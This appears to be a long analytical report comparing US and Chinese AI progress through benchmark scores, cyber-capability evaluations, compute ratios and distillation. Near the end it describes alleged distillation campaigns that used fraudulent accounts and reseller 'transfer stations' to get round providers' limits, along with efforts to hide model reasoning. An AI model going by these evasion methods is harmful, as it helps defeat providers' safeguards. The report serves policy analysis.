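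In July, the best American model led K3 by three points on the Artificial Analysis index. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 18 points. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in between, so an unknown part of the increase is due to the new tests.

### How much computing each answer takes

Models often do better when they can work longer on a problem, so a score also reflects how much compute the tester allows for each answer. Moonshot reported K3's results at the model's maximum effort setting.

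K3 came second to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's private test of long office tasks. It took nearly an hour per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. Artificial Analysis attributes this partly to Moonshot's slow service and partly to the amount of work K3 did. K3 wrote about 120,000 tokens per task, compared with 42,000 for its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, and cost more to run on this test than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. K3 might have ranked lower if the test had set a strict limit on time or tokens.

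K3's result on AA-Briefcase isn't typical, however. Across the whole Intelligence Index, K3 used 21 per cent fewer tokens than K2.6 and scored 13 points higher. It cost $0.94 per task, slightly less than Sol and about half as much as Opus 4.8. Extra computing may therefore explain part of K3's success on long tasks, but not its high overall ranking.

### The larger gap on cyberattacks

The least favourable results for K3 came from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model has to turn each of 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the most serious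 stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest American models reached it on about 20 of the flaws.

The institutes also ran a simulated attack on a company network, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable American models had finished it in six or seven out of ten.

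UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, while Moonshot left them on. This helps explain why K3 looked better in Moonshot's results, but the skills tested probably matter more. Most of Moonshot's 35 results are for ordinary coding, office work, research and images. A model can be close to the frontier in those areas and still be far behind at breaking into computers.

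The institutes call their assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. But the difference between 32 and 76 per cent is too large for this uncertainty to change the conclusion that K3 was well behind.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) also measures the cyber gap in months. The best open-weight model in the study is GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The lag had narrowed from the six to ten months that the institute measured for open-weight models released between January and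 September 2025.

A lag of four to seven months can be consistent with the large difference on ExploitBench, because a sudden jump by the leaders can open a large gap in capability while adding little to the lag at first. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had recorded. Open-weight models could match the American models of February and still be far below those of April.

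UK AISI warns that its results apply only to cybersecurity and can't be used to infer the gap in other capabilities. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it didn't look for the settings that would make them perform best. It doesn't assume that open-weight developers will match the April jump as quickly as they caught up with earlier models.

### When price and adoption matter more

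Many customers care less about how far a model trails the frontier than about whether it is good enough and cheap. A company that wants to sort invoices gains little from a model that can also solve olympiad problems. Stanford HAI expects competition to shift towards cost, reliability and usefulness as the leading models become harder to tell apart.

The evaluations that put Chinese models behind also found that some were very cheap. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found of similar ability and price. DeepSeek's model cost less on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare, ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. UK AISI found a much larger difference when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which had similar skills on its short cyber tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost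 $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28 at advertised prices.

Not all Chinese models are cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a study of how investors responded to DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, notes that Moonshot did not offer K3 as a discount alternative. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens at launch, compared with $4 for K2.6. On the Intelligence Index in July, K3 cost nearly three times as much per task as GLM-5.2 and more than 20 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

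Cheap models that are close to the frontier can spread widely. In a joint congressional report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models. It says companies choose them because they are cheap, perform close to the frontier and can be customised freely, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. If the concern is American dependence on Chinese technology, this adoption matters more than whether Chinese models are five or eight months behind.

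Adoption, though, is a poor guide to who will first develop a new and dangerous capability, or to how long the United States could slow down without losing its lead. It is also harder to measure than capability, because companies can run open-weight models privately. The House Homeland Security Committee acknowledges that much of their use in the United States is hard to track.

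## How fast compute and capability grow for different actors

A company can double its computing power in a year and still lose ground. Its share of the total rises only if it grows faster than the total:

new share = old share × (actor's growth factor ÷ total's growth factor)

Suppose a company has 10 per cent of the world's compute. If it triples its compute while the world's total grows 2.5 times, its share rises to 12 per cent. If it only doubles its compute, its share falls to 8 per cent.

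The formula also gives an actor's growth relative to the world's from the change in its share. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of the world's compute rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Their growth factor over that period was therefore 71 ÷ 63, or about 1.13, times the world's.

### Why OpenAI's compute grew faster than its power

OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity for three year-ends, which Epoch AI converts into compute:

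| End of year | Power | Compute (H100e) | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1,940 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1,550 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | 1,090 |

In two years OpenAI's power grew about 9.5 times and its compute about 17 times. Compute grew faster because OpenAI added newer, more efficient chips, which raised its average compute per watt about 1.8 times. By Epoch AI's figures, an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, needs about 930 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. It has only about a third of an H100's rated speed, so it uses roughly 2,900 watts per H100 equivalent (H100e), compared with 1,453 for an H100 and 826 for a GB200.

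The average power used per H100-equivalent (H100e) falls slowly because old chips stay in use for years. During 2025, OpenAI added 1.3 GW of power capacity and about 1.36 million H100e, so its new equipment used only about 960 watts per H100e.

Both growth factors are approximate because OpenAI rounded its figures. The reported 0.2 GW could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, so power may have grown by a factor of about 8 to 13.

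### The other developers

Epoch's estimates for the other four developers start later, so only 2025 allows a comparison of all five:

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | Growth factor | Share of the five, 2024 | Share of the five, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1.74 million | 4.5 | 26% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 3.8 | 29% | 26% |
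| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 4.0 | 17% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 5.7 | 14% | 19% |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 3.1 | 14% | 10% |

The five companies' combined compute grew by a factor of 4.2. SpaceXAI more than tripled its compute but lost over a quarter of its share of the total, because the others grew faster.

Growth factors are less certain than levels, because they combine the errors of two estimates. If those errors are independent, Epoch's intervals imply about a 95 per cent chance that Anthropic grew faster than SpaceXAI, but only about a 70 per cent chance that it grew faster than OpenAI. Epoch based Anthropic's 2024 figure on spending. For OpenAI that year, an estimate based on spending was higher than one based on power. If the same is true of Anthropic, it grew faster than the table shows.

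Google DeepMind's figure mostly reflects the growth of Google's whole fleet, which grew 3.7 times. Google published no split of its compute for 2024, so Epoch projected the 2025 split backwards with a wider range, which it calls "a fairly unprincipled guess". If Google moved many chips to or from DeepMind during the year, the estimate would not reflect it. Meta's fleet grew only 2.8 times. Its laboratory's estimated compute grew faster, mainly because Epoch assumes that the laboratory's share of the chips rose and that Meta had begun renting some compute.

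### World chip sales and the largest data centre

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

Chip sales can grow at a different rate from the total stock of chips. Suppose the world starts with no AI chips and manufacturers sell 1 million H100e in the first year, 6 million in the second, 15 million in the third and 37.5 million in the fourth. Annual growth in sales drops from 6 times in the second year to 2.5 times in the third and fourth. But the stock goes from 1 million to 7, 22 and 59.5 million, so it still grows 3.1 times in the third year and 2.7 times in the fourth. The world's stock therefore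 probably grew more than 2.5 times in 2025, and dividing OpenAI's growth factor of 4.5 by 2.5 would exaggerate how much its share rose.

Comparing two published totals is also an unreliable way to measure growth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, and in May 2026 Epoch AI put it at around 20 million. Epoch has revised its estimates as well as adding newer chips, so not all of the increase is growth.

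Growth over a single quarter can mislead too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped twice as much TPU compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, reaching 2 million H100e. The number of chips rose by only about 65 per cent, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips. If shipments doubled every quarter, they would grow sixteenfold in a year, but one change of chip generation is not a reason to expect that.

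The growth rate also depends on what the chips are used for. Epoch finds that the world's compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, but its capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times. The second measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in September 2024. By May 2026 Meta's Prometheus site had about 760,000, and Epoch expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July. Google, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all held the record, which passed back and forth between Amazon and Meta between December 2025 and May 2026, so the trend does not describe any single company's growth.

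Compute at the largest site may also grow more slowly from here. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to be the largest site by January 2028, with 3.7 million H100e, which would mean the record doubles about every ten months after July 2026. Companies could still announce larger sites or build faster than planned.

### China's supply

No published series gives a growth rate for China's compute, but the share formula gives a rough estimate for 2026. With the median smuggling estimate, China had about 1.66 million of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 8 per cent. Epoch estimates 2026 production at about 1.1 million H100e for China's own chipmakers and 23 million for Nvidia. If these were the only additions, China's stock would grow by a factor of 1.7 and the world's by a factor of 2.2, and China's share would fall to about 6 per cent.

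To keep its share, China would need another 900,000 H100e from abroad, almost twice what Epoch thinks smugglers brought in during 2025. Google's and Amazon's chips would push China's share down further. China's compute is therefore probably growing quickly while its share shrinks, unless the United States allows large legal sales.

Individual sites follow a similar pattern. Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei doubled to about 130,000 H100e by January 2026, when the world's largest site had 470,000. If Zhangbei hasn't expanded since, its capacity fell from 28 per cent of the largest site's to 12 per cent in six months. Huawei's Horinger site kept pace, growing more than fourfold between June 2025 and August 2026, but it started from only 19,000 H100e.

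### The same lag can be a wider gap

Growth rates also affect comparisons of capability. If a follower stays a fixed number of months behind, the gap in points depends on the leader's speed:

gap in points = lag in months ÷ 12 × leader's points per year

The best ECI score rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models, so a seven-month lag meant a gap of 3.5 points. Since then, Epoch AI has measured a rise of 14 points a year, which makes the same lag a gap of about 8 points.

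Suppose a follower always reaches the leader's level seven months later. When the leader speeds up, the follower keeps improving at the old rate for seven months, and the gap between their scores grows from 3.5 to 8 points. The follower then speeds up too, and the gap stops growing. Someone looking only at scores would conclude that the follower was falling further behind, although its lag never changed. If the gap had stayed at 3.5 points, the lag would have shrunk to three months.

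Anyone who claims that China is catching up or falling behind therefore has to specify whether they mean months or points.

### Is China's lag changing?

The table applies both of the earlier methods, the one-point rule and division by 14 points a year, to Epoch's scores of September 2026.

| Date | Best Chinese model | Points behind | Months, one-point rule | Months, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
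| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 30 March 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 23 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 10.7 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 1 September 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

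The choice of dates can make China appear to be catching up (March to July 2026) or falling behind (the release of DeepSeek-R1 to April 2026).

The argument that the gap is narrowing rests partly on Epoch's figure of four months for early 2026, but that figure was for open-weight models from all countries and used a more lenient rule. The table does show a Chinese lag of four to five months in early April, but it lasted only a few weeks. Tom's Hardware also cites Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months, which is for open-weight models too.

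Longer averages suggest that the lag changed little from 2023 to 2026. Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025 is seven months, and its comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 in autumn 2026 gave six to seven months. Applying the one-point rule to every day from January to August 2026 gives an average of about six months.

They can still hide movements within it. By the same daily calculation, the lag averaged about three months in the first half of 2025 and five in the second half. DeepSeek-R1 had come out only five weeks after OpenAI's o1, and for the rest of the year American models moved further ahead. (Epoch's published minimum for 2023 to 2025 is four months, but it comes from older scores, so it isn't directly comparable.)

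Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu AI, suggested in January 2026 that the gap was widening, and the scores fit his remark. In mid-January China's best model was 8.6 points behind, up from 2.7 the previous July, and the lag had grown from about three months to seven. Two weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, and the lag fell below six months.

Growth rates don't settle whether China is catching up with the United States either, because the result depends on the starting model. From DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to Kimi K3 in July 2026, China's best score rose by almost 16 points a year, compared with 14 for the United States. Starting with DeepSeek-R1, released less than four weeks after DeepSeek-V3, lowers China's rate to 12. A straight line through every Chinese model that set a national record since DeepSeek-R1 rises by about 11 points a year, which would mean that China has been slowly losing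 ground. But that line starts when China was unusually close to the United States.

### How release dates move the lag

Much of the movement in the table comes from the timing of model releases. Between 30 March and 7 April 2026, the lag under the one-point rule fell by three months because Alibaba and Zhipu each released a model. On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the lag calculated from points rose from 6.5 to 9.2 months in a day. That release didn't change the lag under the one-point rule, which depends on when the United States passed China's current level.

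Errors in the scores add to the problem. Kimi K3's 90 per cent interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Even if the American scores were exactly right, its lag on release could have been from 2.8 months at the top of that range to 5.3 months at the bottom. An analyst can't detect a change of a month or two in the lag from one model, and only a handful of Chinese releases a year are clearly better than the one before.

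A company's lag also depends on how often it releases models. If each new model is L months behind when it comes out, and the company releases one every T months, its lag grows from L at one release to L + T just before the next, and averages L + T/2. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. If each were 4.4 months behind at release, as Kimi K3 was, Moonshot's average lag would be 7.4 months. If it released a model once a year with the same lag at release, the average would rise to 10.4 months.

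A delay at Moonshot alone would affect China as a whole less, because another Chinese company would probably fill much of the gap. Chinese companies take turns in the lead, and four of them set nine national records between them in the year to September 2026. A delay that affected all the Chinese companies would matter more.

### The reports of November 2026

Restricted access to American chips could be such a cause. In late November, after the new US rule on rented compute took effect, Tom's Hardware wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. It gave no method for this number, but it started from Mozilla's figure of three to six months and argued that chip restrictions and better protection against distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) would add to the lag.

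A Reuters article, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, describes delays to Chinese model releases but gives no lag in months. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but unnamed sources said the launch could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. One source thought Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027.

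These delays can't yet show what effect the rule has had. One source blamed GLM-5.5's delay partly on safeguards against distillation. Data centres that already served Chinese customers also still had until February 2027 to obtain a licence. Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same month, so its users had a new model while they waited for the flagship.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap to widen in the near term. He thinks safeguards against distillation will affect smaller updates first, because developers use other models' outputs mainly in the later stages of training. Limits on rented compute would affect flagship models more, since their first stage of training needs the most computing power. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expects Moonshot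 and Alibaba to be more exposed than developers that already train partly on Chinese chips.

GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will provide a better test than any estimate made in November. If they come out four or five months behind the best American models, as Kimi K3 did, the restrictions will mainly have made Chinese releases less frequent. If they come out eight or nine months behind, Chinese developers will have fallen further behind in what they can build.

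## How much of a capability lead a compute advantage buys

The new restrictions will leave Chinese developers with less compute. How far that sets them back depends on how much of a lead extra compute gives, and so far it seems to have given surprisingly little. American companies have many times as much compute as Chinese ones, but their best models are only six or seven months ahead. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model lagged by three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

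### Ratios from 3.5 to 16

The size of the puzzle depends on which compute ratio one starts from. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, puts the American advantage at five to one. The group estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 per cent, and it expected little change through 2027. Its spending figures imply a similar ratio, about 6.4 to one, for compute bought in 2025. Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips that year and, by the group's tentative estimate, paid about 60 per cent more for compute than they would have without export controls.

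Epoch AI's customs-based shares, 72 per cent for the United States and about 10 per cent for China, are the best national figures and give a ratio of about seven to one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* uses a ratio of ten to one, but that ratio compares Anthropic's spending with the combined spending of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, so it describes a small Chinese developer's position better than China's.

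The highest ratio, 16 to one, comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. ChinaTalk describes it as a comparison of the top American and Chinese laboratories that includes the chips Chinese laboratories rent abroad. 80,000 Hours presents it as a ratio between the two countries, which is hard to reconcile with other estimates. American companies owned roughly 15 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies used about 2.1 million, including smuggled and rented chips, so the national ratio was about seven. A ratio of 16 between laboratories is more plausible. The five leading American developers used about 6.1 million H100e, so a ratio of 16 implies that the top Chinese laboratories used about 380,000, less than a fifth of the total for all Chinese companies.

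### Turning a ratio into months

IFP starts from its ratio of 16 and looks at how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. It concludes that the compute advantage alone should give American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. A simple formula helps to explain why such a large ratio is worth so little time. It is an illustration, not IFP's own calculation:

lead in months = 12 × ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

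A developer with R times as much compute as a rival leads by ln R / ln g years, where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. The formula assumes that both developers' effective compute grows at the same rate and that they use their compute equally well. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is one year behind, and a developer with a hundredth is two years behind.

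IFP's result corresponds to a g of about 13. That is a believable number, since the five leading developers' combined compute grew about 4.2-fold in 2025. Better algorithms and data would have to supply roughly another threefold gain. With the same g, the other ratios give these leads:

| Compute ratio | What it compares | Source | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | One leading US laboratory and a Chinese counterpart | Parrack | 5.9 |
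| 5 | National shares of advanced chips, 2024 | AI Futures Project | 7.5 |
| 7 | National shares of compute supplied since 2022 | Epoch AI | 9.1 |
| 10 | One US company's spending and that of two small Chinese companies | Epoch AI | 10.8 |
| 16 | Top US laboratories and Chinese laboratories | IFP | 13.0 |

Each doubling of the compute ratio adds just over three months to the lead, whether the ratio goes from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100. Converting the ratios into months therefore resolves much of the puzzle. Parrack's ratio of 3.5 would account for the whole observed lead, while IFP's ratio implies a lead twice as long, so something else must have cut it in half. The ratio between laboratories matters most here because laboratories, rather than countries, train models, but the two estimates of that ratio are the furthest apart in the table.

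The estimated lead also depends on the choice of g. If effective compute grew only sixfold a year, a 16-fold advantage would give a lead of almost 19 months. If it grew 30-fold, the same advantage would give a lead of less than ten months, because the follower would reach the leader's earlier levels sooner.

Followers may also improve faster than leaders. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the compute needed to match a level somebody has already reached might fall 60-fold in a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's current level in less than seven months without buying any more chips. A commenter objects that the estimate depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods,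 so later models could match them with much less. Leaving out those two models should bring the result close to older estimates. Any catch-up rate of this kind also includes the benefits of copying, so an analyst who uses one can't make a separate deduction for copying.

The formula is a poor guide to single models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, and speculatively guesses that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1. Under the formula, a tenfold ratio should have put R1 almost 11 months behind o1, but by the one-point rule it was about one month behind on release. Epoch points out that developers were then racing to work out reasoning, which improved efficiency far more than most innovations do.

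### Inventing faster than the leaders

A technique shrinks the American lead only if it helps Chinese developers more than American ones. If both sides become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute is still tenfold. Epoch AI applies this test to three ways Chinese developers might narrow the gap: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' ideas and training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

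A shortage of chips might push developers to invent new methods. DeepSeek, for example, invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. Small developers can also take more risks, because a failed training run costs them less. But new methods have to be tested at scale, and AI companies already spend most of their compute on experiments. Some inventions also save more compute in larger training runs, including the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Epoch notes that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. It therefore thinks the companies with the most compute are more likely to innovate faster.

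China may already have more published researchers than the United States, but the AI Futures Project doubts that this would make up for having fewer chips. It concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would barely matter. In its model, having a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best in the field, speeds up progress only 25 times, because they all need compute to test their ideas. These figures seem to suggest a larger effect than the group concludes. If speed rose as a constant power of the number of researchers, two to four times as many would make progress 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast, though this wouldn't offset a sevenfold shortage of compute.

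### Copying ideas

Ideas spread when researchers talk, change jobs or publish. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough for others to reproduce it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80 per cent on one measure of accuracy, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold 2, and may have needed about half the compute. Several companies likewise built reasoning models within months of o1.

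Copying still takes time. If a new training run takes three months, a follower that understood a rival's method on the day of release would be three months late, and it usually has to find out first which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need for research. American companies can also read Chinese papers and examine Chinese open-weight models. For these reasons, Epoch doubts that copied ideas help the followers enough to make up for a tenfold gap.

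ChinaTalk argues that other developers can gain by waiting. Leading laboratories pay a premium for new training data and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises on. Months later, other developers can often buy the same material for far less. A company that pays a tenth of the price for the same training can spend the savings elsewhere.

### What distillation can add

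Distillation favours followers, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Leaders have to develop many new skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that work. American firms now use more than half of their computing resources for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can avoid some of this computation by training on solutions that a stronger model has already found.

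DeepSeek showed how well this can work by using R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The training needed about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The table gives the results Epoch AI cites. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
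| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model almost matched its teacher on MATH but fell 22 points short on GPQA. Epoch finds that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA, but by several orders of magnitude on MATH. A single test can therefore make distillation look far more powerful than it is across a wide range of tasks.

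Epoch's broader evidence is weaker. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's small "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56 per cent of comparisons, but mini models often do worse on knowledge-heavy questions. The first example measures training data and the second measures model size, and neither converts directly into compute.

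Epoch's weak guess is that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Developers still need their own reinforcement learning to build reasoning skills across many kinds of task, and American companies can keep their best models from the public. Epoch concludes that the three routes together probably can't offset a tenfold gap, but doesn't rule it out.

### Does distillation recover half the lead?

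IFP estimates from evidence such as the R1 experiments that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This is consistent with the formula, since four times the chips would reduce a 16-fold gap to fourfold and shorten the lead by 6.5 months at a g of 13.

The result matches the observed lead, but so do other combinations. The table shows the lead that remains if distillation is worth nothing, a doubling of Chinese compute or a quadrupling:

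| Compute ratio | No gain (months) | Worth 2 times the compute (months) | Worth 4 times the compute (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| 16 | 13.0 | 9.8 | 6.5 |

A 16-fold ratio with strong distillation, a sevenfold ratio with moderate distillation and a fivefold ratio with almost none should each produce a lead of roughly six or seven months, so we can't tell from the observed lag which case is true. The claim that distillation recovers half the lead therefore depends on the ratio of 16 and on experiments with small models. DeepSeek also had full access to R1's reasoning, whereas American developers try to hide their models' reasoning.

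The observed lead is also uncertain. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's average of seven because American developers hold back finished models longer than Chinese developers do. If the true lead is nine months, only four of IFP's 13 months need another explanation. ChinaTalk still suspects that China gains more than 6.5 months from following the United States, because distillation is only one of the ways it does so. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, the Hindustan Times reports.

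CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains why nobody has directly measured how much distillation helps Chinese models. A researcher would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark results are ambiguous. Chinese models do relatively well at coding and worse on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, which could mean that coding skills are easier to distil or that Chinese companies put their limited resources into skills they can sell.

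### The accusations and the denials

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. CNAS says that even a third of this would exceed the data used to fine-tune R1, about 6.4 billion tokens, by orders of magnitude, but these figures imply 8 to 21 times as much. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and it attributed over 151 million of them to Alibaba.

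That month, two American security agencies and the FBI made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu in a joint advisory, described in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies said the companies had used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and spread their requests over many accounts.

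CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would not invest in these campaigns unless they were worthwhile. It also points to MiniMax, which reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This is good evidence that the companies valued the data, but it doesn't show how many months they gained. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert calls the impact of the alleged operations "very mixed" and says most distillation uses a model to clean up and refine existing data. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain China's progress, since Chinese labs also publish real innovations.

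Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese officials have defended distillation to their American counterparts as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments, The Straits Times reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models.

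Independent evidence shows that distilling American models is common in China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. Many of these projects aim to build small, cheap models for particular jobs, though, so they are weak evidence of how Moonshot or DeepSeek reached the frontier. By contrast, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance pull ahead.

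Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute. Chinese models compete with Claude at lower prices, and Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) asks Congress to clarify that "distillation attacks" are illegal. Anthropic also holds the account records behind its accusations, so outsiders can't easily check its figures or its judgement of which customers were distilling. The government's advisory may not be fully independent, because American developers see most of the relevant traffic. On the other hand, Anthropic has adopted new safeguards to stop distillation even though they might reduce its revenue by about 5 to 7 per cent, according to the Hindustan Times.

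These safeguards could provide better evidence than any estimate so far. Anthropic says the safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers now recover hidden reasoning in under 1 per cent of attempts, down from 54 per cent. If distillation recovers half the lead and the safeguards last, Chinese models should fall several months further behind. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk notes that a coding model's actions stay visible when its reasoning is hidden, so Chinese developers can still learn from the code it writes and the tools it uses. The new limits on rented chips took effect at about the same time as the safeguards, so their effects will be hard to separate.

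### The largest project and the national total

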